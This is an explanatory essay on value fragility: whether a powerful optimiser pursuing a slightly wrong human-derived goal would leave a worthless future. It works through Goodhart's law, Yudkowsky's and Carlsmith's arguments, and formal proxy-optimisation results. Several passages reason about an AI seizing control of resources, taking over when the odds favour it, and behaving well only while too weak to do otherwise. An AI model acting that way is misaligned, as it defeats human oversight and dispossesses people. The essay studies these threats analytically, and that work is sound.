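# Whether an unlimited optimiser with human-derived goals would leave a future without human value

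## The question and the terms it uses

Researchers in AI safety have long discussed a thought experiment about a machine that pursues a goal without limit. The machine is extremely good at finding ways to reach the goal, nobody can stop it, and the goal comes from human values but does not match them exactly. The question is whether the resulting world would contain anything valuable by human standards.

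In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short comment for the website Edge.org, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern behind the worry. When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result. Russell summarised the problem as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want" and compared it to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

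The neglected variables go to extremes because they compete with the ones the goal includes. *Edge instantiation*, an essay on the same pattern, gives the example of maximising the number of smiles in the world. This goal doesn't specify how big a smile should be. Smaller smiles use less material, so the highest-scoring plan makes each one as small as possible and fills the world with tiny smiling shapes that nobody intended.

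Russell qualified his claim with "often". Stuart Armstrong pointed out in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* that the claim is not obviously true when the variables in the objective need only take plausible values. An optimiser running a factory has a reason to strip everything around it for parts if its goal is to make as many widgets as it can, but it may have no such reason if its goal is to make the usual number.

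### The three assumptions

In a concrete version of the thought experiment, engineers collect millions of human judgements about which of two outcomes is better and train a system to produce outcomes that score well by those judgements. In every case they check, the system's ranking agrees with theirs. The system then gains the power to rearrange the Earth, and later other planets and stars, and arranges them to get the highest score it can.

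The question assumes that the optimiser has great capability, meaning skill at finding the outcomes that rank highest by its goal and the steps that lead to them. It also assumes unlimited reach, meaning the optimiser can bring about any physically possible outcome and nobody can prevent it. Capability and reach are separate. The best chess programs, for example, play far better than any human but can affect only the game.

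No real optimiser is unlimited, and writers assume an unlimited one for different reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose argument that human value is fragile started much of this debate, uses the assumption in *Omni Test* to find faults in a design. He asks what an AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could directly bring about any outcome. If its code would then do harm, he counts that as a bug, however unlikely the situation. He compares this to NASA engineers discovering that their rocket will explode if four planets line up. They would fix the code even if no such alignment was due for a century. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, assume arbitrarily powerful optimisation so that they can set aside the hard problem of predicting how capable future systems will be. They take no position on whether such systems are realistic. Conclusions drawn from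 the assumption are therefore conditional, and turning them into forecasts takes a further argument about what real systems could achieve.

The remaining assumption is that the objective is human-derived. People may write it down, the system may learn it from data or feedback, or the system may build a model of human judgement and pursue whatever that model predicts people would approve of. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives the usual reason to expect the objective to differ from what people intend. Developers have trouble expressing high-level human aims in formal mathematics, so the objective they specify is only a proxy for their intentions even before training begins.

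Having goals derived from human values also distinguishes this optimiser from the familiar example of a machine that turns the universe into paperclips. The paperclip goal is not based on human values, and few people doubt that a universe of paperclips would be worthless to people. A goal that matches human values in most respects is much harder to judge.

### Utility, proxies and reflection

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. If a family gives a week at the seaside 10, a week in the mountains 6 and a week at home 0, those numbers are its utility function for holidays. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth explains that decision theorists normally treat two utility functions as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. So saying that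 a world has "zero value" means nothing until someone chooses the zero point.

An optimiser is a process that makes outcomes ranking high on some goal more likely, and the more powerful it is, the more likely it makes them. A cook who tries ten random recipes and serves the best one is a weak optimiser for taste, while one who could try a million would be a strong optimiser. The definition does not require desires or awareness, so natural selection would qualify for some goals. Formal definitions add conditions on what happens as the power grows without limit.

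True utility is how good an outcome is by the human standard in question. It is usually too complex to write down, so the optimiser pursues a substitute, called the proxy. Neth's everyday examples include test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research.

Neth also notes that proxies can go wrong in different ways. Suppose that a person's health depends on sleep and exercise, and that sleep matters twice as much. A proxy that counts only exercise omits sleep. One that weights them equally includes both but gives sleep too little weight. A count of gym visits measures neither, and it works only as long as people who visit the gym exercise there.

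The proxy could stand for people's current values or for their values on reflection, which are what they would endorse after adequate information and thought. A shopper who prefers the cheaper of two shirts may stop wanting it on learning that children sewed it. A whole society's values can also differ from those it would hold on reflection. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the long-run future, notes that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and that often even the victims did not see these as wrong. An optimiser that perfectly served the opinions of such a society would have made that society's errors permanent, because those opinions were a bad proxy for the values its members would have held on reflection.

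### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for the purpose of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) stated the idea more precisely, saying that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy for it. They distinguish four mechanisms, which Garrabrant had set out in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

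Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus random error, the options with the highest scores tend to have had lucky errors as well as real merit. Garrabrant's example is that height helps in basketball, but the best player when he wrote was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not play as well. If the goal and the error both follow a bell curve around zero with the same spread, an option that scores 4 on the proxy is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 3 is worth 1.5, so the top scorer is still the best choice. This is why Garrabrant calls the regressional kind the most benign, although it affects every imperfect proxy.

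Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades raises the class average without teaching them anything.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own aims. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. An optimiser with unlimited reach has no rivals, so this mechanism matters mostly before the optimiser gains its power. Garrabrant includes in this category an AI that does what people want only while it is too weak to do otherwise.

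The thought experiment depends most on extremal Goodhart, in which a link that holds in ordinary conditions breaks in extreme ones. Among ordinary basketball players, height is linked with skill. But Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 metres) because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all. A scout who picked the tallest person alive would have done worse than one who picked somebody merely tall.

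Garrabrant describes a small mathematical model of this, illustrated here with numbers. Each outcome is a point on a graph, with the proxy U on the horizontal axis and the goal V on the vertical axis. The points form a bell-shaped cloud around zero in which U and V have a correlation of 0.8, but only points within a circle of radius 5 are possible. An optimiser draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest U. With a thousand draws, the winner has a U of about 3.2 and on average a V of about 2.6, so selecting for U has also raised V well above zero. As the number of draws grows without limit, the winner moves towards the rightmost point of the circle, where U is 5 and V is 0, because the boundary of what is possible then determines the result and the correlation no longer matters.

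A V of 0 is the average of the whole cloud. The unlimited optimiser has lost everything the moderate one gained, but it has not reached the worst point in the circle, where V would be −5. If the boundary had a different shape, the same search could end at a much higher or much lower V. Goodhart's law does not specify that shape, so it cannot show by itself that an optimised world would be worthless. Showing this would require additional claims about which outcomes are possible and how people would value them.

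Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways in which a link can fail at the extremes. One is model insufficiency, where someone fits too simple a formula to a limited range of cases. Suppose true utility is x − x³/10,000 and every observation lies between x = 0 and x = 5. Within that range, the straight line "utility equals x" is off by at most 0.0125, but at x = 200 it predicts 200 when the true figure is −600. The other is a change in regime, where the formula is correct within the observed range but the world works differently outside it. For instance, the relationship between wind speed and height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

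Forethought's discussion of wellbeing suggests how human values could fail in this way. Hedonists think wellbeing consists of good experiences. Others think it consists of getting what one wants, or that it also includes goods such as knowledge and friendship. These theories currently have similar practical implications, because money, education and health usually make a person better off under all of them. But a civilisation that could design new kinds of minds might fill the world with beings in permanent bliss who know nothing and have no friends. A hedonist could consider this close to the best possible future, while someone who believes in the other goods could see it as an almost total loss. Evidence from ordinary lives would reveal little about which theory a system had learned.

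### Extinct, worthless, disappointing or worse

Discussions of the thought experiment often run together several bad endings. Human extinction is one. Kovarik and colleagues set out a representative argument for it, without endorsing the conclusion:

1. Attempts to specify human values in full will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to ground in physics.
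2. A system with a misspecified goal has a reason to disrupt its environment, since it can take apart almost anything for resources.
3. Humans need their bodies and their environment to survive, so enough disruption kills them.
4. Restrictions on the system fail if it is powerful enough, for example because it can act through other people or build tools that the restrictions do not cover.

Extinction and the loss of value are different things. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers human extinction a useful concept that does not cover all the cases of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in *Existential Risk* covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. As the reference entry *Existential risk* notes, "humanity" in this context does not mean the biological species.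 The last human could therefore die and leave worthy successors behind. People could also survive in a world that was no better than an empty one.

The second case, a world worth nothing, requires a zero point. Forethought defines one by comparing gambles. A near-best future is more than twice as good as some other future if a 50/50 gamble between the near-best future and near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. On this scale, near-term extinction has a value of zero. The top of the scale is the "best feasible" future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90% of that value, and a "mostly-great" future has at least 50%.

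A world far below its potential can look very different from a worthless one. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people with little suffering, even among animals, and argues that it might still miss most of the value humanity could achieve. For example, it might be too small if a galaxy of flourishing lives is worth billions of times more than one solar system of them. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against picturing a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value as barren or hollow. Our own world with all the harm removed might have no more value than that.

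The warning applies to value fragility, the claim that a world intensely optimised for slightly wrong values is worth very little by the standard of the right ones. "Very little" could describe either a universe of microscopic smiles or a paradise confined to one planet. An argument that an imperfect optimiser would lose 99.999% of the available value does not establish which of these the optimiser would produce.

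Finally, a world can be worse than nothing if it contains enough suffering or other things people have reason to hate. Some models exclude this possibility. Forethought treats the value of the future as a product of many factors, and *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that factors between zero and one can never multiply to a negative number, although futures of negative value are easy to imagine. The objection also matters for an unlimited optimiser, because a scale that stops at zero rules out mistakes in the goal that would be worse than extinction.

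### Having control and seeking it

Whether a system would try to get control of everything is a separate question from what it would do with that control. A system whose goal matched human values perfectly might still seek control, because control helps with almost any long-range aim, and people might be glad of what it did afterwards. If an attempt was likely to fail and failure would seriously set back its goal, a system with a badly mistaken goal might never try.

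In the thought experiment, the system has control from the start, and the question is how good the resulting world would be. The system's motives for seeking power matter only where they also affect what it does with that power, as they sometimes do. For example, Yudkowsky recommends in *Omni Test* that an AI that acquires a new capability should pause until its programmers approve its use. If such a system gained unlimited power overnight and the safeguard worked, it would suspend itself and leave the world as it was.

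## The argument that human value is fragile

The best-known argument that an imperfect goal would ruin the future is Eliezer Yudkowsky's January 2009 blog essay *Value is Fragile*. Yudkowsky claimed that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit human morals and "metamorals" in detail. Metamorals are roughly the standards people use to criticise and revise their morals.

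He thought a good future did not have to look human. It could be a galaxy of strange beings enjoying pleasures that no present-day person could understand. But he thought such a galaxy would come about only if something that valued it worked to produce it.

The essay is short and informal, and Yudkowsky wrote that a full defence would draw on three quarters of his earlier posts. Set out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

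1. Human value has many dimensions and does not reduce to a single one such as happiness.
2. Some of these dimensions are so important that losing just one ruins the whole future.
3. A strong optimiser does not preserve what its goal omits.
4. Nothing else in the universe would restore the missing value.

It follows that if a strong optimiser's goal lacks one of these crucial dimensions, the future it creates will be worth almost nothing. Yudkowsky himself limited the second premise. He thought there was more than one dimension whose loss alone would destroy all value, but not that this was true of every dimension.

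### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky had already argued for the first and third premises in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 essay. He imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner therefore sees only histories in which the outcome occurred. The device has no mind and works only by changing the odds. If it resets 99% of the histories in which a coin lands heads and 1% of those in which it lands tails, the odds go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

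In the story, a fire traps the owner's elderly mother in a building. The owner uses a wheelchair and can't go in to get her. The pump can't take instructions in English, so the owner identifies the mother with a photograph and sets the pump to favour histories in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump also avoids histories in which the user presses its Emergency Regret Button, but a burning beam crushes the owner before they can reach it. This outcome scores highly under the pump's settings because the mother is far from the building's centre and the button hasn't been pressed.

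If the owner had ruled out explosions, the mother might instead fall from a window and break her neck. Each new rule blocks one bad outcome, which the owner has to foresee. A human rescuer needs no rule against blowing up the building, because they can foresee that it would kill the mother and they want her to live. The owner also cares about her health and state of mind, and would prefer a firefighter to carry her out rather than a giant purple monster. They would accept the death of the family dog to save her but would rather avoid it. Yudkowsky concluded that a complete description of such judgements would be finite but very long, and that no shorter wish is safe.

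How badly the same mistaken wish turns out also depends on how strongly the pump favours greater distance. Suppose that without the pump, a rescue that leaves the mother 30 metres away is 100,000 times as likely as an explosion that throws her 100 metres. If every extra 10 metres doubles a history's chance of escaping a reset, the explosion gains a factor of 128, but the rescue is still about 780 times as likely. If every extra 10 metres multiplies that chance by ten, the explosion gains a factor of ten million and becomes 100 times as likely as the rescue.

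In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay because people were citing it as a prediction that AI would fail to understand human values. He replied that his point was about how much information a goal must contain for a system to pursue what people want, and that the pump is not an AI. A system could predict human judgements perfectly and still pursue something else.

### Minds that lack one value

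*Value is Fragile* supports the second premise with three imaginary minds. The first has nearly all human values but no sense of boredom. It might find the single best experience and replay it forever, everywhere it could reach.

Yudkowsky argued that only a limited form of boredom is useful to every intelligent mind, so boredom's usefulness does not guarantee that other minds would have the human kind. For example, someone with 1,000 evenings and ten restaurants should try each a few times and then eat at the best one on all the remaining evenings, because exploring stops being worthwhile once there is little left to learn. Humans want novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky regarded as a peculiarity of how our species evolved.

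The second mind values the feelings that people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about. It feels as though it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but none of this has happened. The third mind values everything people value except subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky was unsure how consciousness works, and therefore whether such a mind is possible, but he thought a universe that nobody experiences might as well not exist.

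These cases are not equally convincing. A hedonist could regard an endlessly repeated perfect moment as close to the best possible future, and would not mind that the feelings of discovery were false. But a universe without experience would have no value to a hedonist, or to anyone else who thinks nothing can be good unless somebody experiences it. One dimension whose loss would remove all value is enough for the second premise. If experience were the only such dimension, though, a goal could omit many other things people care about and still produce a future with a great deal of value.

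### Fragility and reflection

Yudkowsky's three minds each lack an entire dimension of value. Many readers drew a broader lesson from them, that even a slightly wrong goal would be disastrous. In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith stated this lesson precisely. Suppose two agents, A and B, have slightly different values on reflection. Carlsmith defines value fragility as the claim that if something optimises the future intensely for A's values on reflection, one should by default expect the result to be "quite low in value" by B's standards.

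He distinguished this from extremely non-convergent reflection, his name for the claim that if A and B start with slightly different preferences, desires and ethical convictions, one should expect the values they would endorse after reflection to differ at least somewhat. Value fragility instead concerns what happens when something optimises the values people arrive at through reflection.

Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose all humans would agree on one theory of wellbeing if they thought about it long enough. Their values would then converge, but a machine with a slightly different theory might still fill the universe with things that all those humans considered worthless. Now suppose two sisters reflect for years and end up disagreeing slightly about whether music matters more than painting. Their values have not converged, but a world optimised for either sister might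 have plenty of both arts, and the other sister might love living there.

If both claims were true, most people would have reason to dread a future optimised for someone else's considered values. Carlsmith doubted this. He guessed that slightly different versions of one person would often reach the same values, and said he would not be surprised to find other people's ideal futures pretty great.

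He also gave exceptions to value fragility. If A wants at least one paperclip and B wants as many as possible, A will be happy with B's ideal world, although B will not be happy with A's. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering may accept a universe of paperclips or rocks, since nothing in it suffers. If A cares somewhat about how things go by B's standards, A's ideal world may contain much that B values. Value fragility is therefore a claim about what to expect by default, and whether it is true depends on which values one compares.

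Carlsmith suggested that it might be better to drop reflection from the definition and compare any two slightly different value systems. A machine that fills the universe with paperclips is just as bad for people if, on reflection, it would have chosen staples. But unreflective values can contradict each other, and then it may be unclear what optimising them would mean.

### Value as a product of many factors

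Forethought's essay makes a more systematic case for the second premise by listing decisions that a rich, peaceful society could get wrong without noticing. The society might treat digital minds as property, which could be a moral disaster if those minds matter. If it instead gave them full voting rights, they could multiply quickly and take control, which could be a disaster if distinctively human values matter. It might fill space with copies of one excellent life and lose almost everything if diversity is important, or ban the most valuable goods, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. Often, none of the options in such a decision is safe on every reasonable moral view.

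To show how one mistake could spoil an otherwise good future, Forethought models the value of the future as a product of N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the expected value of the future is (1/2)^N. With five factors, this is about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of the others is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are at least half as good as the latter.

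Human lives sometimes seem to work this way. Forethought describes someone who has good relationships, material comfort and everything else they need, but suffers from severe depression or chronic pain. Only one problem separates this person from the best life feasible today, yet their wellbeing may be much closer to average.

The calculation assumes that the factors multiply, so it is not evidence for the second premise. If the factors were added instead, a single bad one would remove only its own share of the value. The result also depends heavily on the number of factors, which nobody knows. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future could have as little as 10<sup>−20</sup> of the value of a near-best one. The example of depression is better evidence, but it supports a milder conclusion, since many people with depression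 have lives well worth living.

An unlimited optimiser would also push the factors in its goal close to their maximum, while the levels of the omitted factors would depend on how it used resources, so the factors would not be drawn at random. Even if value is the product of these factors, the result is close to worthless only if an omitted factor ends up close to zero.

Forethought also examines which moral views make excellent futures rare. On a linear view, using twice the resources equally well produces twice the value. Humanity could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Controlling all the galaxies would not be enough either, because the best uses of resources are probably far better than nearly all others.

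On a bounded view, value has a ceiling, and a modest civilisation might get close to it. But many bounded views are still demanding, such as those that add up good things and bad things separately and give each total its own ceiling. In a vast civilisation, even a tiny proportion of bad things is a large amount and can bring the bad total near its ceiling. Forethought calculates that on one natural version of this view, using one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of resources for bad things would keep the future below half of the best feasible value. A bounded view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling can be more forgiving, but Forethought finds such views implausible.

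All these results concern the difficulty of reaching half of the best feasible value, so they support a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky's.

### Missing noses and the most face-like face

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples remove one component of value entirely, so they show little about the effects of smaller mistakes. One could just as well call human faces fragile because a face without a nose doesn't look normal. An image generator trained on photographs almost never leaves out the nose, though a child drawing a face from memory might. Grace looked at a website of computer-generated portraits and found that almost none had any obvious deformity.

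Grace suggested that forgetting a component was a natural worry in 2009, when researchers seemed more likely to write human values down by hand. A system that learned values from a lot of data would probably make subtler mistakes. She could not think of a slight difference that would clearly be catastrophic, and wondered whether it would be a disaster if an AI had a slightly different concept of justice, or valued satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy.

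Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares replied that the most face-like image possible, according to the AI, does not look human. A generator produces typical faces, while an optimiser looks for whatever gets the highest score. When researchers adjust an image to maximise the response of part of an image-recognition network, without further precautions, they tend to get noise and strange patterns. Defenders of Grace's argument pointed out that people do not use face generators this way, and that the face a generator treats as most typical looks ordinary.

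Soares's comparison fits an unlimited optimiser better. Someone who wants the best possible essay is not looking for the most typical one, and the optimiser in the thought experiment searches for the best possible world by its own standard. Grace's point about faces is good evidence that a learned goal would not simply omit something as basic as the nose is to a face, but it is much weaker evidence about what would score highest if a system could search every possible arrangement of matter.

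Another reply to Soares is that a system can have values without searching for whatever triggers them most strongly. A person who wants a loving relationship does not usually look for the partner who would produce the strongest possible reaction in the part of their brain that recognises good partners. An AI with learned values might be similar, in which case it would not be the kind of optimiser the thought experiment assumes, and the danger from maximising a learned standard would not arise in the same way.

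Grace had published an earlier version of her objection in 2019, and the AI researcher Alex Turner argued in response that the debate was missing some details. He described fragility as sensitivity, or how much the final outcome changes when the starting point is altered, so measuring it requires specifying what is altered and what happens next. Removing a term from a utility function is different from changing the data that a system learns from. Even with the same flawed goal, a system that maximises without restraint may produce a very different world from one that uses mild optimisation, which deliberately stops short of the maximum.

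Turner thought this explained why people talked past each other. Someone who imagines a powerful maximiser taking over quickly will call value fragile, while someone who imagines many limited AI systems, kept roughly in line by incentives, will say it is not. They could disagree even if they agreed exactly on how far the AI's goal was from human values.

The researcher John Wentworth added that they might not agree on that either, because there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two goals. Goals that seem similar to a person may be far apart in an AI's internal representation of the world. Typing one wrong variable name barely changes the text of a goal but may change its meaning enormously. Anyone who claims that "slightly wrong" goals are disastrous therefore needs to define "slightly".

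The thought experiment assumes an unlimited optimiser, which answers one of Turner's questions, but it doesn't specify which errors the goal contains. Carlsmith thought the strength of the optimisation mattered most when the error was small. Paperclips are so different from what humans value that even a weak optimiser for paperclips would produce little that people value directly. But two slightly different ideas of honesty or helpfulness would usually lead to the same actions, and might lead to different ones only in extreme circumstances.

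In his November 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepted that even minor flaws could be a problem in a system that optimises extremely hard for long-term results. He was less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares because he thought people did not need to build such systems.

### Whether anything would bring the value back

The fourth premise is that a superintelligence with a flawed goal would not correct it. Yudkowsky argued that it would have no reason to see the goal as a mistake, even if the goal led it to repeat one experience forever. A paperclip maximiser, for example, chooses whatever leads to the most paperclips, and giving itself a love of novelty would lead to fewer. People would consider the change an improvement, but they would be judging it by a human standard that the machine does not share.

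This shows why the optimiser would not aim for a good future, but it does not yet show that the future would be bad. Things that nobody aimed for, such as pleasant weather, can still be good. Turner identified the missing step. A decent world by human standards requires resources, and most goals are best served by using those resources for something else.

Carlsmith considered another way to complete the argument, based on extremal Goodhart. Extreme optimisation may break the link between the proxy and true utility, so that a high proxy score no longer gives any information about true utility. The best estimate of the optimised world's value would then be that of a random arrangement of matter. Most people would find such a universe dull and empty, although someone who cared mainly about preventing suffering might be content with it.

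Under either version, human value might still survive if the goal gives some weight to what people want, since the optimiser would then have a reason to leave them something. Carlsmith called this "niceness" and pointed out that it may not be enough. Someone can sincerely wish ants well and never change their plans for one, because other priorities always matter more. The optimiser would also need to know how to help people by their own standards without mixing in too many of its own ideas.

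### What the paperclip example assumes

Carlsmith warned that the paperclip example relies on several assumptions that might not hold for a human-derived objective. A paperclip maximiser values only one thing. Its goal is linear in resources, so the billionth tonne of metal is as useful to it as the first. It also gives equal weight to all times, however distant. A system whose goal covered only the next year would have no use for galaxies it could not reach by then.

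Changing one of these assumptions would not necessarily make the future valuable. An AI could value many different things, none of which people value. Even if its goal included something people love, it might get more utility by spending its resources on other parts of the goal. Variety alone would not make a world valuable either, since few people would want a universe filled with the digits of pi, which never settle into a repeating pattern.

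The assumption about resources has more complicated effects. Suppose an AI can get 99% of its possible utility from one solar system and needs all the other galaxies for the last 1%. While other agents can still resist, it has little reason to fight them. If cooperating guarantees it the solar system and a failed takeover leaves it with nothing, trying to take over is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 99%. An AI with a linear goal would gamble on even a very small chance of getting all 20 billion galaxies, because one solar system is almost nothing by comparison.

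An AI with unlimited reach can take everything without risk, so even a small gain is a reason to do it. Carlsmith noted that such a system might take over even if a human-controlled world would already give it 99% of what it wanted. It would lack this reason only if further resources did nothing to advance its goal.

The 99% goal does reduce how much utility the AI loses by leaving resources for people. If the last 1% of its utility is spread evenly over 20 billion galaxies, leaving one galaxy for people reduces its total utility by one part in two trillion. An AI with a linear goal would lose one part in 20 billion. Both losses are so small that even a slight concern for people could outweigh them, but an AI with no such concern would not accept either loss.

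How much people would lose by getting only that galaxy depends on their values. If human value is linear in resources, they would lose nearly everything they could have had. If one galaxy full of flourishing lives is almost as good as 20 billion such galaxies, they would lose very little.

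## Objectives that leave out something people care about

Yudkowsky's third premise was that a strong optimiser does not preserve what its goal omits, and he supported it with stories such as the Outcome Pump. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved a version of this premise for a simple mathematical model. The model can also be used to calculate how much value is lost when a goal omits something, and the loss depends on details missing from the stories.

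### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. True utility rises whenever any feature rises. Each feature has a lower bound. Raising any feature uses more resources, and only states whose total resource use stays within a fixed limit are possible.

People in the model cannot change the world themselves. They give a robot a proxy objective that depends on only some of the features, and the robot changes the world bit by bit, by any route, until the proxy is as high as the limits allow.

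Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four numbers at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers' proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

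Suppose that no feature can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 3 while diversity and well-being start at about 6.4, for a total of 18.8. As the system raises revenue and engagement at the expense of the other two, the total at first rises, reaching 20 when all four features stand at 5. The proxy can still go higher, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which brings the total down to 14.1.

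The proof that omitted features always end at their lower bounds is by contradiction. Suppose the proxy is at its maximum while diversity, which the proxy doesn't include, is still above its minimum. Reducing diversity slightly leaves the proxy unchanged and frees resources. Spending those resources on revenue raises the proxy, so it wasn't at its maximum. The same argument applies to every omitted feature.

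Leaving out something people care about need not make the outcome worse. Neth gives an example in which x and y can add up to at most 5 and true utility is x + 2y. An optimiser whose proxy counts only y would put everything into y. An optimiser for true utility would do the same, because each unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x and both count equally towards the limit.

Neth also points out that the proof requires the proxy, but not true utility, to rise with each of the proxy's features, so the result covers proxies that have no value in themselves. If people care only about x, and someone chooses y as the proxy because the two have usually gone together, the optimiser will still drive x to its minimum as long as x and y compete for the same resources. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post about a different form of Goodhart's law, describes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work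 as a formal version of the extremal Goodhart argument.

### How much value is lost

Neth uses a smaller example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither of which can fall below zero. True utility is x + y, and resources are limited so that 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> can be at most 20. Each extra unit of a feature therefore takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best possible state divides the resources equally, with x and y both about 3.32, and has a utility of about 6.64.

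Suppose that beauty is too hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The optimiser reduces y to 0, which still uses 1 of the 20 units, and spends the other 19 on happiness. Since 2<sup>4.25</sup> is about 19, it ends near (4.25, 0), with a true utility of 4.25. If the world started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, people are worse off. If it started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, they are slightly better off. In both cases the optimiser has eliminated beauty, and true utility is about 64% of the maximum possible.

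Neth does not work out what happens when the features multiply. Suppose that true utility is x times y, so that happiness and beauty are each worth nothing without the other. The best state is the same as before and now has a utility of about 11. Optimising the proxy also leads to the same state as before, but the utility there is now 4.25 × 0 = 0, which is lower than at either starting point.

| True utility | Start at (2, 2) | Start at (3, 3) | Best possible | Maximising x, if y can fall to 0 | Maximising x, if y cannot fall below 1 |
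|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 4 | 6 | 6.64 | 4.25 | 5.17 |
| x × y | 4 | 9 | 11.04 | 0 | 4.17 |

The optimiser, the proxy and the final state of the world are the same in both rows, so whether that world is worthless depends on how happiness and beauty combine in people's values. It also depends on the lower bound for beauty. The last column shows that if some beauty is indestructible, the world keeps more than a third of the possible value even when happiness and beauty are multiplied.

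The contrast grows when the proxy is nearly complete. Suppose the proxy is the sum of nine out of ten features, with a cost limit of 100 and the same doubling costs. Leaving out the tenth feature loses only about 6% of the best possible value if true utility is the sum of all ten, because the optimiser puts the freed resources into the other nine, but it loses all of the value if true utility is the product of all ten.

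Human values probably include both features that act like terms in a sum and features that act like factors in a product. Most people would think a world without music poorer but still good, so music is like a term in a sum. Some people see no value in a universe without subjective experience, and for them it is more like a factor in a product. The theorem shows that an omitted feature will reach its minimum, but people have to consult their own values to tell which kind of feature it is.

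### The theorem on arbitrarily low utility

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is a stronger result about how bad the outcome can get. It assumes that, for any level of true utility, however low, the set of states that are within the cost limit and at least that good is compact. Here, this means that the set includes its own boundary and does not extend infinitely far in any direction. Roughly, if someone keeps changing the world in one direction, they eventually reach a state that is either beyond the cost limit or worse than that level.

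If this condition holds for every level, maximising any incomplete proxy will bring true utility to or below the chosen level, provided that a feature the proxy leaves out has a low enough lower bound. If the condition fails, this outcome is not guaranteed.

The proof extends the earlier argument. Compactness ensures that among the states at least as good as the chosen level, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the optimiser can reduce an unmentioned feature slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, unless the feature is already at its lower bound. If the optimiser can do this, the states with the highest proxy scores of all must be worse than the chosen level.

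Neth's example meets the condition when true utility is x + y, happiness plus beauty, and changing the lower bound for beauty shows what the theorem adds. With a lower bound of 0, the final utility is 4.25. If beauty can fall to −5, with negative numbers representing ugliness, the final utility is about −0.7, and if it can fall to −100, the final utility is about −96. Happiness never gets above 4.33, because 2<sup>x</sup> cannot exceed 20. In the last case, the optimiser lowers beauty by 100 to raise happiness by less than 0.1, because its objective does not count ugliness as a loss.

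Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if each feature's sensitivity declines towards zero as the feature increases. A feature's sensitivity is the true utility people gain when a small amount of extra resources goes into it. Such a decline is a version of diminishing returns, so the condition is less unusual than it sounds.

Neth nevertheless objects that compactness is too weak to show that a proxy will do harm, because the theorem applies only when lower bounds are low enough, and they may not be. For instance, the example that starts at (2, 2) satisfies compactness, yet people end up better off than they began.

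The compactness assumption is also too strong, because it excludes every true utility function that has a lower bound. If utility cannot fall below some level, the set in the theorem contains every state the cost limit allows, including states with ever lower amounts of each feature, so it extends infinitely far. A proxy can still fail when there is a limit on how bad things can get. Neth converts x + y into a score between 0 and 1 that ranks all the worlds in the same order. Compactness no longer holds, but the optimiser still goes to (4.25, 0), and people who started at (3, 3) still prefer what they had.

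The second objection is relevant to whether the future would be worthless. If there is a worst possible world, the theorem's guarantee of arbitrarily low utility cannot apply, and people need another way to find out how close the optimised world would be to the worst one.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance
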